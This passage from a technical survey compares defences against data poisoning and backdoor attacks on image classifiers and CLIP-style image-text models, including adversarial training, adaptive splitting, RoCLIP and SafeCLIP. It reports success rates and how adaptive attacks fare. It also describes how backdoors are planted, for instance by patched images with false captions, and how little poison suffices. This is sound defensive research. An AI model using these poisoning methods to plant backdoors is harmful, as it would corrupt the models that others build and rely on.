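This method cut the success rate of a targeted attack without a trigger from 100% to 10%, with 88.64% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 cut it to 5%, but with 77.80% accuracy. Both methods took about 40 minutes. Against a hidden-trigger backdoor, which keeps the patch out of the training data, the success rate fell from 55.59% to 24.78%.

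Adversarial training worked less well against visible patches, because the worst patch is hard to find. When Geiping and colleagues optimised a patch for each batch, training took six hours and a checkerboard trigger still succeeded 62.70% of the time, more than twice as often as with CutMix.

### What the theory says about the link

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove that adversarial training can defeat a backdoor under certain conditions. They consider two-class tasks and a dirty-label attacker. Their theory uses memorisation capacity, the number of regions outside the ordinary data that a type of model can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly. If the capacity for triggered inputs is zero, their attacker cannot implant a backdoor. If it is at least one, a backdoor exists, and the attacker needs a large enough number of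 poisoned examples rather than a fixed share of the dataset.

If the changes permitted in adversarial training include adding the trigger patch, the network must label a patched ship "ship" to fit a clean image but "cat" to fit a poisoned one. With enough poisoned images, no model can do both across the dataset, so the training loss on worst-case images stays high. The defender either gets a model that resists the backdoor or sees the high loss and rejects the data.

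*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these results and reports a test on MNIST. Without adversarial training, the backdoor worked every time at 5% poisoning and above, while with it the backdoor's success rate was between 0% and 5%. The error on worst-case training images rose from 9% on clean data to 13% at 5% poisoning and 41% at the highest poisoning rate.

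Weng and colleagues' seemingly contradictory result on the same dataset came from a sticker on correctly labeled images, which created no conflict between a clean image and a poisoned one. A high-contrast sticker would also exceed their pixel budget. The theorem also assumes that the defender knows which changes to permit and can find the best possible model. Neither assumption holds for a neural network trained on unknown poison. The warning sign may also be hard to see on photographs. Weng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified about half of all perturbed test images, so a rise of four percentage points would not stand out.

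Manoj and Blum also prove that a method for filtering out enough poison can be turned into a method for learning a backdoor-resistant model, and vice versa, although their proof loses a factor of two in the amount of poison it tolerates. Under their assumptions, adversarial training does not avoid the problem of telling poisoned examples from clean ones.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result. Every classification task allows at least one of three things: a watermark based on a backdoor, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack that fools every defender with comparable resources. Some tasks allow both a watermark and a defence. In this setting the person who trains the model plants the watermark, so the theorem shows what is possible but is not a guide to training on poisoned data.

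### Using adversarial examples to repair a model

Adversarial examples can also help after the backdoor has formed. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun et al., 2024) searched for small changes to images that would make a backdoored model misclassify them as any other class. The model assigned more than 40% of the changed images to the backdoor's target class, whereas a clean model's mistakes were spread almost evenly over the classes.

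They prove a version of this for linear models. Let $P$ be the trigger, $n$ the number of poisoned images, $K$ the number of classes and $\tau$ the margin by which the model separates clean images. If $r$ is the adversarial change and $r_P$ is the part of it that points along the trigger, then under limits on $\tau$ and the budget

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \ge \frac{(\sqrt2-1)\,n|P|^2}{\sqrt{(\sqrt2-1)^2 n^2|P|^4 + \left(n|P|^2 + \frac{\sqrt2\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}\right)^2}}$$

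As the amount of poison increases, the right-hand side approaches 0.38. This is far more than the roughly 0.02 typical of a random direction in a CIFAR-10 image, but it still allows an angle of about 67 degrees between the change and the trigger. The theorem therefore supports a clear tendency for the change to point toward the trigger, but not the close resemblance that Niu and colleagues infer from it.

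Their repair method fine-tunes the backdoored model on its own adversarial examples with the original labels, which acts somewhat like training on triggered images with correct labels. It then fine-tunes on unaltered images to recover accuracy, and repeats both steps. It can start from a random 10% of the poisoned training set because it also filters that sample and unlearns the images it flags. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rates of five attacks to between 0.31% and 1.44%, and accuracy was at least 92%. The filtering probably explains much of the difference from adversarial training on the full poisoned dataset, where false labels keep reinforcing the trigger.

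Related repairs search specifically for changes that behave like triggers. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes i-BAU, which looks for one change that works on many images, and SAU, which looks for changes that fool the original and repaired models in the same way.

The absence of such changes is not a reliable test for backdoors. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) ran similar searches on backdoored networks and concludes that a backdoor may be present even when no adversarial examples lead to the target class. It also describes alternative triggers, which are patterns other than the attacker's that activate the same backdoor. A repair that stops the original trigger may leave these working.

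### If the model has to be adversarially robust

Some models need protection against altered inputs whatever the state of their training data. A defender in this position can reduce the risk of strengthening a backdoor:

1. Filter the data with an ordinarily trained model before starting adversarial training. This order follows from the poor performance of activation filters on robust networks, although Weng and colleagues did not test it.
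2. Include worst-case warps as well as pixel changes. The composite method's pixel budget of 2/255 is much smaller than the usual 8/255, so a defender who needs the larger budget has to raise it and measure the accuracy again.
3. Plant a clean-label corner patch and a faint overlay in a trial run, and check whether adversarial training makes either of them work better.
4. Apply a repair such as Neural Cleanse to the finished model. Weng and colleagues recommend this combination as a quick way to get both kinds of robustness.

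High accuracy on adversarial examples is no evidence that the model lacks a backdoor. Poison can also stop adversarial training from making a model robust. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who changes every training image by up to $\varepsilon$, strengthening faint patterns that agree with the label. Adversarial training with a budget of $\varepsilon$ can then fail. A budget of $2\varepsilon$ is always enough, because changes of that size to the poisoned image cover every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original. In practice they suggest 1.5 to 1.75 times $\varepsilon$, which is 12/255 to 14/255 for a model meant to withstand changes of 8/255. Gao, Wu and colleagues' patch still worked every time at 12/255, so a defender who follows this advice has even more reason to add warps.

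Fast adversarial training replaces the repeated search for adversarial examples with a single step, and the network can suddenly start resisting only single-step attacks. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a CIFAR-10 run in which the final model correctly classified 76.62% of single-step adversarial examples but none of those made with ten steps. They found that the single-step changes had come to contain class-specific patterns, which the network was using much like triggers, although nobody had poisoned the data. Fine-tuning on clean images helped only temporarily. A defender who uses the fast method should test the network with a multi-step attack throughout training.

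## Choosing a method for an image classifier

Each method covered so far relies on an assumption about the poison that an attacker may be able to violate. A defender with about ten clean images per class should usually start with adaptive splitting, which stopped most attacks in published tests and reduced accuracy only slightly. The table compares the main options. Its accuracy column gives the percentage points lost on CIFAR-10 relative to undefended training.

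| Method | What it assumes about the poison | What it needs | Accuracy lost | What has got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-backdoor learning | The network learns it faster than clean images, and it has one target class | A loss threshold that suits the attack; about one ordinary training run | 5.5 | WaNet, multi-target attacks, Blended on larger photographs |
| HARVEY | The same | A finely set loss threshold; about two ordinary runs | 0.2 | Nothing in its designers' tests, which included no multi-target attack |
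| Decoupling | Its labels conflict with what the images show | Long training without labels | 2.7 | The input-aware attack; BadNets on Tiny-ImageNet |
| Adaptive splitting | The same, and a network can learn the trigger in one epoch | Ten clean images per class; about three ordinary runs | 0.9 | Blended and label-consistent, when four of 100 seeds were poisoned |
| CutMix | Pasting over part of an image hides the trigger | A small change to the training code | None | Five of six attacks |
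| DP-SGD | It works through a few unusually influential examples | Separate gradients for every example; a noise level | 33.4 | The input-aware attack; patches on 5% of the data |
| Partitioned voting | The attacker changed only a few examples | Dozens of models, all of which must run on every input | About 25 | Conspicuous patches on a few hundred images |
| Composite adversarial training | Small warps or pixel changes disrupt the trigger | A search for the worst change to every batch | 12.8 | A random overlay on CIFAR-100, about a quarter of the time |

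Most of the accuracy figures are averages over six attacks and come from Gao and colleagues, who chose the best settings for anti-backdoor learning and DP-SGD separately for each attack. The HARVEY figure comes from Zhao and Wressnegger, and the composite adversarial training figure comes from Gao, Wu and colleagues.

### Training time

Gao and colleagues also timed the three methods that split the data into pools. These are their averages over six attacks:

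| Dataset | Method | Training time | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Anti-backdoor learning | 3,200 seconds | 88.7% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive splitting | 9,990 seconds | 93.3% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Decoupling | 45,850 seconds | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| ImageNet subset | Anti-backdoor learning | 3,855 seconds | 80.2% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet subset | Adaptive splitting | 27,030 seconds | 82.7% | 0.3% |
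| ImageNet subset | Decoupling | 223,100 seconds | 82.0% | 18.4% |

On CIFAR-10 the times come to about 0.9, 2.8 and 12.7 hours. On the ImageNet subset, decoupling took 62 hours.

Decoupling can be faster than the comparison suggests. Gao and colleagues ran its self-supervised stage for 1,000 epochs, whereas Huang and colleagues, who designed the method, ran it for 100 to save time. If that stage's time scales with the number of epochs, the shorter version would take about 5.2 hours on CIFAR-10 and 17 hours on the ImageNet subset, roughly twice as long as adaptive splitting. Huang and colleagues estimate that self-supervised training takes about four times as long as ordinary training, and the final semi-supervised stage about twice as long.

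The 3,200 seconds for anti-backdoor learning cover one run, but Gao and colleagues tried six thresholds for each attack. Six runs would take about 5.3 hours, nearly twice as long as adaptive splitting.

### Why results for anti-backdoor learning disagree

Three papers report very different average attack success rates for anti-backdoor learning on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues, who designed the method, report 7.69% over ten attacks. Gao and colleagues report 2.1% over six, and Gao, Wu and colleagues report 61.16% over seven.

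The 2.1% depends on tuning. The method pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below a threshold $\gamma$, and Gao and colleagues kept the best of six values of $\gamma$ for each attack. A real defender has to choose one value without knowing the attack. Averaging their published runs at each value shows the attack success that this defender would face:

| Dataset | $\gamma=0$ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Best value for each attack |
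|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 19% | 53% | 84% | 87% | 87% | 85% | 2.1% |
| GTSRB | 21% | 83% | 83% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 0.6% |
| ImageNet subset | 34% | 44% | 76% | 11% | 10% | 11% | 0.5% |
| VGGFace2 subset | 68% | 71% | 51% | 71% | 73% | 74% | 50.3% |

Li and colleagues used 0.5 throughout their main tests. In Gao and colleagues' runs, five of the six attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at least 99.9% of the time at that value, but it stopped five of six on the ImageNet subset. The best single value for CIFAR-10 is 0, and Refool still succeeded 99.7% of the time with it. On VGGFace2, attacks succeeded 50.3% of the time on average, even with the value tuned separately for each attack.

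Gao, Wu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0 because they found that it detected poison better. A loss is never negative, so at this value the first stage is ordinary training, which Li and colleagues had found to isolate poison poorly. In Gao, Wu and colleagues' tests, which attack succeeded depended on the dataset. The label-consistent attack succeeded 0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85.95% on CIFAR-100, while a 3-by-3 checkerboard patch succeeded 94.28% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0% on CIFAR-100.

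The threshold does not explain all of the disagreement. On a ResNet-18 with $\gamma$ at 0 and 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, WaNet succeeded 2.2% of the time in one paper and 98.59% in the other. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, BadNets succeeded 3.04% of the time in Li and colleagues' tests and 100% in Gao and colleagues'. Li and colleagues used a smaller network and twice as much poison, and unlearned the isolated images for 20 epochs, while Gao and colleagues unlearned them for five epochs at five times the learning rate. Nobody has changed these settings one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

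### Tuning without knowing the attack

A defender who does not have the trigger cannot choose settings by attack success, but can use clean accuracy instead. In Gao and colleagues' runs, choosing the threshold with the highest clean accuracy would have stopped all six attacks on CIFAR-10 and all six on GTSRB. This is probably because a bad threshold makes the method isolate and unlearn clean images, which lowers accuracy.

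The same rule would have failed on the ImageNet subset, where the most accurate models under the Blended, WaNet and input-aware attacks were all backdoored, with attack success rates of at least 99.8%. A defender cannot tell in advance whether the rule will work on their dataset.

The rule also needs a clean test set. If the defender instead holds out part of the supplier's data, and 5% of it is poisoned, a fully backdoored model matches the supplier's labels on the poisoned images, which adds nearly five percentage points to its measured accuracy. Under Refool on CIFAR-10, the best working threshold beat the best failed one by only 2.4 points, so the defender would have chosen a backdoored model.

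Defenders should therefore give more weight to methods tested against every attack with the same settings than to published results that used the best setting for each attack. Gao and colleagues ran decoupling and adaptive splitting with mostly fixed settings. For adaptive splitting, they adjusted a learning rate on VGGFace2 and shortened training on GTSRB, but both changes depend on the dataset, which the defender can see.

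### How the designers tested informed attackers

Huang and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both tried to break their own defences with attackers who knew how the defence worked.

Decoupling relies on poisoned images lying near clean images of their true class once the network has learned features without labels. Huang and colleagues tested an attack designed to prevent this. The attacker trained a feature extractor on clean CIFAR-10 images, then adjusted the trigger so that poisoned images would cluster tightly together and far from every real class. The trigger could cover the entire image, even if that made it obvious. The attack succeeded 99.70% of the time on an undefended model but only 1.02% of the time on a model trained with decoupling, which had an accuracy of 93.21%.

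Gao and colleagues' main attack on adaptive splitting, a trigger designed to keep the loss on poisoned images from falling quickly in the test epoch, succeeded 99.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% against adaptive splitting. They also ran it against the other two methods, with different limits on how far the trigger could change each pixel:

| Largest pixel change | Anti-backdoor learning | Decoupling | Adaptive splitting |
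|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 8/255 | 99.7% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 16/255 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 32/255 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

Decoupling withstood the attack designed to defeat it but failed completely against the strongest version of an attack designed to defeat a different defence. The 1.02% is therefore evidence only that one attack failed, and the same caution applies to the 1.4%.

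Both teams give an explanation that also weakens their tests. The attacker designs the trigger on a substitute model, but the defender's model starts from different random weights and trains differently. Huang and colleagues think this is why the trigger loses most of its effect. Both triggers still worked on undefended models trained from scratch, so they remained easy to learn. The property meant to fool the defence probably didn't carry over to the defender's model.

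An attacker could simulate the whole defence many times and look for a trigger that works in most runs. Gao and colleagues partly tested this by also training the substitute with their defence's semi-supervised loss, and attack success stayed below 5%. But they attribute much of the attack's failure to the defence's changing data pools, which their substitute did not reproduce. Instead of optimising a trigger, an attacker could also keep the labels correct or use several target classes.

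### What later tests found

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and four network designs. They found that a defence's performance varied substantially with the setup and got much worse on harder datasets and against subtler triggers. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Few papers tested clean-label attacks or reported running time, and almost none tested their defence against an attacker who knew how it worked. Abad and colleagues propose no defence of their own, so they had less reason than most to favour one method.

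*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) compares its own method with eight others on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Across six sets of results, anti-backdoor learning flagged 0% to 95% of the poisoned images, adaptive splitting 12% to 100%, and decoupling 30% to 100%. Adaptive splitting and decoupling put about half of the clean images in the suspect pool, so a random split would have caught about 50% of the poisoned images, far more than adaptive splitting did in its worst case. This is the strongest published evidence against relying on adaptive splitting alone, although it comes from a paper promoting a competing method.

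Anti-backdoor learning remains weak against attacks with several target classes. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022) tested it on GTSRB with a patch whose target class depended on the image's original class, and the attack succeeded 93.93% of the time. In tests by Gao and colleagues, a similar attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 2.7% of the time, but again with the best threshold for that attack.

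*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, the 2026 successor to HARVEY from the same two researchers, is meant to avoid both seeds and long training. It measures the network's uncertainty about each image after every epoch and averages this over many epochs. The network quickly becomes certain about poisoned images, so the method keeps the images with high average uncertainty and trains a new model on them. The averaging matters because the gap between clean and poisoned images nearly disappears late in training, when a single measurement often selects many poisoned images. For WaNet, the method needed an additional step that makes the network less certain about hard clean images.

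The paper reports that the method stopped every attack tested, with little loss of accuracy and about the same training time as an ordinary run. It is a promising choice for a defender without seeds, but other groups have had little time to test it. It also still assumes that the network learns the trigger quickly. If the network learns a multi-target trigger slowly, the images carrying it could look like the hard, informative images that the method keeps.

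### Why every method needs an assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that any defense has to assume something about the data or the attack, because otherwise nothing distinguishes a trigger from an ordinary feature.

Two ImageNet examples support this. In the first, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to label other animals as cats if the animals wore hats. The training pictures are plausible and correctly labelled, and an honestly collected dataset could also contain many cats in hats. In the second example, nobody altered the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture made an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", because the model had learned to rely on the ball wherever it appeared. The ball meets most definitions of a backdoor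 trigger.

These natural backdoors are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most known backdoor attacks, including patches and triggers that vary with the image. Natural backdoors are also harder to remove than planted ones. Wang, Zhai and colleagues designed a training method that resets neurons whose behaviour has become too linear, which they consider a sign of a backdoor. The method cut the success of planted backdoors by a factor of about 55, but cut the success of natural ones by a factor of only 1.75.

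Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by what they assume, and each assumption suggests an attack:

- **Poisoned images stand apart in the network's features.** An attacker can design poison that blends in.
- **The trigger has a certain size or shape.** A hat is neither small nor faint.
- **Poison makes the model worse at its ordinary task.** A clean-label attack need not.
- **Common features are enough to learn the task.** Partitioned voting relies on this, because each of its models sees only a small part of the data. Many real classes depend on rare examples, which explains why voting loses so much accuracy.

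Decoupling would probably miss the hat attack, because it looks for labels that conflict with the picture, and a cat in a hat is correctly labeled as a cat. Anti-backdoor learning would catch the hat pictures only if the network learned them faster than it learned easy, unaltered pictures. Voting does not depend on what the trigger looks like, but its guarantee covers only a few altered images.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average performance on examples that have feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

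$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A feature is strong if one more training picture containing it helps a model recognise it. A rare dog breed is a strong feature, while grass is a weak one because another picture with grass in it changes little. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure the strength of a small red square placed on 1% of the images. Their practical method approximates this calculation, then removes the examples that contain the strongest feature.

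Their main argument for the assumption is that an attacker cannot easily break it without weakening the attack. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for the defender to remove the weaker one first. This is reasonable if the defender cares only about security. But even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, and removing it might delete a rare breed that the model is supposed to recognise.

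### A worked decision

Suppose a company buys 50,000 small labelled photographs in ten classes from a supplier. The company also has one graphics processor and 100 photographs, ten per class, that its own staff took and labelled. Adaptive splitting suits this case because the staff's photographs can serve as seeds, its designers also used 100 seeds, and a run should take about three hours on one processor.

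1. **Use all 100 verified images as seeds.** They would make a poor test set anyway. At 93% accuracy, a measurement on 100 images has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, more than the 1.8-point gap between adaptive splitting and decoupling.
2. **Set aside 2,000 of the supplier's images for testing.** Accuracy on these is only a rough guide, because some may be poisoned.
3. **Plant known triggers in a copy of the training data.** Put a corner patch, a faint overlay and a warp on about 400 images each, with a different false label for each group. Add faint stripes to 400 images of a fourth class and keep their labels correct. The stripes test the kind of clean-label attack that Gao and colleagues left out.
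4. **Train an ordinary model on this copy.** This takes about an hour and shows which of the planted triggers work without a defence. A trigger that fails here says nothing about the defence.
5. **Run adaptive splitting on the same copy.** Measure each trigger on the test images, leaving out those that already belong to its target class. At 93% accuracy, ordinary mistakes account for about 0.8%. Most published failures are close to 100%, so a real failure should be easy to see.
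6. **If every planted trigger fails, run the defence on the original data** with the same settings. The three training runs take about seven hours in total.

If one of the planted triggers survives, the company should try HARVEY or coreset selection on the same copy, since neither needs seeds. It should choose one method and one group of settings that stop all the planted triggers, rather than tuning for each trigger. It can also repeat the trial with only 75 images per trigger, because adaptive splitting did somewhat worse at low poisoning rates.

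If the photographs fall into 100 classes, the company would have only one seed per class, too few for adaptive splitting. A method without seeds is then safer, and the verified images are more useful for checking the result.

After the final run, staff should look at the few hundred images whose loss fell most in the last test epoch. If many of them share a label and a visible mark, the mark is probably the supplier's trigger. Staff can then add the mark to the test images and measure whether the finished model responds to it.

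## Pretraining image-text models on web data

OpenAI trained CLIP, its 2021 image-text model, on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Nobody reviews such pairs by hand, because avoiding that work is the main reason for using web data. An attacker only has to publish captioned images where a crawler will find them, and needs to poison a far smaller share of the data than attacking a classifier usually requires.

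### How CLIP learns and what a poisoned pair does

CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns each picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector of the same length. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image vectors $z^I$ and caption vectors $z^T$, training minimises

$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z^I_j,z^T_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z^I_j,z^T_k)/\tau)}\;-\;\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z^I_j,z^T_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z^I_k,z^T_j)/\tau)}$$

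The first half of the loss is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second half is low when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. SimCLR's loss has the same form but compares two distorted copies of one image.

To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose caption is most similar to the picture. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images. The user can also train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the image vectors of a labelled dataset.

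An attacker can implant a backdoor by putting a patch on pictures of various things, such as ships and dogs, and giving them captions about cats. Training then moves the vectors of the patched images towards those of the cat captions. It could also lower the loss by moving the caption vectors towards the image vectors, which would not help the attacker. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, avoid this by using many different captions, since the model can move the patched images more easily than every caption about cats. In one of their backdoored models, two unrelated pictures typically had a similarity of 0.78 with the patch, compared with about 0.1 without it.

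### How little poison is enough

Carlini and Terzis poisoned Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. With 300 patched images, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor worked about half the time in zero-shot classification. They also tried a targeted attack on a single image, without a trigger. With three copies of that image with false captions, or 0.0001% of the data, the attack succeeded 40% of the time. In a set of 15 million pairs, it succeeded 20% of the time with 15 copies.

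The number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the dataset. An attack with 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75, it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs. Larger networks were easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a network with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked at 5 million, and worked consistently at 30 million.

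### Why methods for classifiers transfer badly

Many classifier defences need a fixed list of classes. Adaptive splitting, for example, starts from ten clean images per class, but a web dataset has millions of different captions and no classes. The poison is also much rarer than in attacks on classifiers. If 300 of 3 million pairs are poisoned and a defender isolates 1% of the data for unlearning, as in anti-backdoor learning, at least 29,700 of the 30,000 isolated pairs are clean.

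The loss doesn't reliably identify the poison either. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) ranked pairs by their average loss over the first ten epochs. With a patch on 0.01% of the images, a poisoned pair had a lower loss than a clean pair only 28% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For nine other attacks, the figure was between 47% and 64%. The researchers suggest the ranking is noisy because each pair's loss depends on the other pairs in its batch.

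Removing pairs whose image and caption match poorly works only at very low poisoning rates. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, tested such a filter on targeted attacks after one epoch of training on a million pairs. They knew which pairs were poisoned when they chose the threshold, but a real defender would not. Removing 75% of the poisoned pairs also removed 15.7% of the clean pairs at a 0.005% poisoning rate, 44.3% at 0.01% and 98.3% at 0.1%.

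At the lowest poisoning rate, poisoned pairs tended to match worse than clean ones, but at 0.1%, a quarter of them matched better than 98% of clean pairs. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate therefore cannot tell whether to suspect the best-matched or the worst-matched pairs. Even at 0.005%, the attack succeeded more than half the time after the filter had removed 85% of the poisoned pairs.

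### RoCLIP: borrowing captions from a pool

Yang and colleagues' own defence, RoCLIP, regularly trains images on captions other than their own. It keeps a pool of caption vectors, 2% the size of the dataset, and replaces the oldest after every batch. Two epochs out of three use the ordinary loss, and in the third, each image trains with the most similar caption in the pool. A patched image of a ship whose caption mentions a cat will probably be matched with a caption about boats. RoCLIP also distorts the images much as SimCLR does, and deletes, swaps or replaces words in the captions.

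The defence depends on the patched ship lying closer to boat captions than to cat captions early in training. Yang and colleagues checked this with 15 copies of a deer picture paired with truck captions. Most clean images were matched with captions of the right category, and the deer was matched with captions that weren't about trucks.

When training on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP cut the number of successful targeted attacks from 15 to two, out of 16 target images, and the success rate of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. Borrowing captions every second epoch stopped all 16 targeted attacks at poisoning rates of up to 0.5%, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 21.3%.

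Much of the protection comes from the distortions. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, the patch backdoor's success rate fell from 42.3% to 0.33% with distortions alone and to 0.67% with the pool alone. Targeted attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time with distortions alone and 0% with the pool alone. Distortions alone also gave the best linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10, 72.9%, compared with 67.1% for the full method and 62.1% for ordinary training. A defender worried mainly about patches could therefore start with the distortions, which take little compute and improve the model.

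### SafeCLIP: separating the pairs before joint training

The same three researchers later designed SafeCLIP, which tries to set most poisoned pairs aside before the model has learned from them. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, found that with 0.01% poison, one epoch of ordinary CLIP training made poisoned pairs indistinguishable from clean ones by similarity. SafeCLIP therefore begins without using the pairs at all:

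1. **Train each encoder separately for five epochs.** The image encoder sees only images and the text encoder only captions, so neither can link a patch to a false caption.
2. **Run one pass of the joint loss over all pairs**, at a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This loosely aligns the two encoders.
3. **Split the data.** Compute the similarity of every image to its caption and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the results. A pair joins the safe set if it has more than a 90% probability of belonging to the curve with the higher average. All other pairs are "risky".
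4. **Train on both sets.** Use the joint loss only on the safe set, with distorted images and captions. On the risky set, keep training the two encoders separately.
5. **Split again after every epoch.** Rank the pairs by similarity and let the safe set grow by 1% of the dataset each time. A poisoned pair that got in earlier can drop out again.

The separate training in steps 1 and 4 uses SimCLR's loss but replaces one of the two copies being matched with that copy's nearest neighbour in a random pool. Two copies of a patched ship share the patch, so ordinary SimCLR can gather all patched images into one cluster. The nearest neighbour is more likely to be a ship without a patch, which makes the patch less useful for matching. Without this change, up to a quarter of the targeted attacks succeeded.

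Step 2 is necessary but must be brief. With one pass, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs entered the first safe set. With no pass, 12.28% did, because the encoders were not aligned and so similarity meant little. With two passes, 6.8% did, because the model had begun to learn the false captions.

Yang and colleagues tested both defences on Conceptual Captions and on Visual Genome, a much smaller set of described photographs. The poisoning rate was 0.05% for targeted attacks and BadNets, and 0.15% for the rest. The table gives attack success rates:

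| Attack | Conceptual Captions: undefended | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Visual Genome: undefended | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 93.75% | 0% | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| BadNets | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Label-consistent | 58.3% | 0% | 0% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Blended | 100% | 0% | 0.3% | 90.3% | 9.6% | 5% |
| WaNet | 96% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% | 0% | 0% |

The targeted results again come from 16 images. A run with no successes in 16 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%.

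SafeCLIP's main advantage over RoCLIP is accuracy. Averaged over ten test datasets, SafeCLIP exceeded ordinary CLIP by 0.9 percentage points in zero-shot accuracy and 0.5 points in linear-probe accuracy, while RoCLIP was 9.7 and 8.3 points below ordinary CLIP. On ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy was 19.4% for ordinary CLIP, 18.2% for SafeCLIP and 5.8% for RoCLIP. Part of RoCLIP's gap may come from shorter training. It trained for 24 epochs and the other two for 48, because longer training with RoCLIP lets more attacks succeed. SafeCLIP takes about 30% longer than ordinary training.

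### How SafeCLIP's designers attacked it

Yang and colleagues considered attackers who use correctly captioned poisoned images to target SafeCLIP's separate image training, much like Saha and colleagues' attack on self-supervised learning. At poisoning rates of up to 0.15%, SafeCLIP put 94.5% of the poisoned images in the risky set, and the attack never succeeded in a linear-probe test.

This is less reassuring than it looks. If 0.15% of a million pairs were poisoned, the other 5.5% would be about 80 poisoned images that the model trained on with the joint loss from the start. A linear probe is also the easier test to pass, because Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor can work in zero-shot classification and fail in a linear probe.

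The paper argues that SafeCLIP would stop a second adaptive attack, which blends images of two classes step by step, but reports no experiment on it. SafeCLIP did stop attacks that combined three triggers, with one target class or several. The most direct way to beat the split would be to design poison that scores a high similarity after the warm-up, but none of these attackers did this.

The method's designers acknowledge that at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the warm-up no longer separated most of the poison.

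### Tests by other researchers

Huang, Erfani and colleagues tested both defences on the 2.3 million Conceptual Captions pairs they could still download. The Nashville attack applies the Nashville photo filter to the whole image. The last column gives results for their own method, which removes outliers from the data and then trains an ordinary CLIP model.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Undefended | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Outliers removed |
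|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Nashville | 0.1% | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 9.6% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
| Blended | 0.1% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| Targeted | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

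SafeCLIP and RoCLIP both stopped the patch attack with false captions, but the Blended attack succeeded more than half the time. Yang and colleagues had reported a success rate of at most 0.3% for Blended on this dataset. The targeted attack result appears to rest on a single image, so it shows only that the attack can work. The accuracy results are closer to those Yang and colleagues reported. SafeCLIP matched ordinary training at about 17% accuracy on ImageNet, and RoCLIP lost up to five percentage points.

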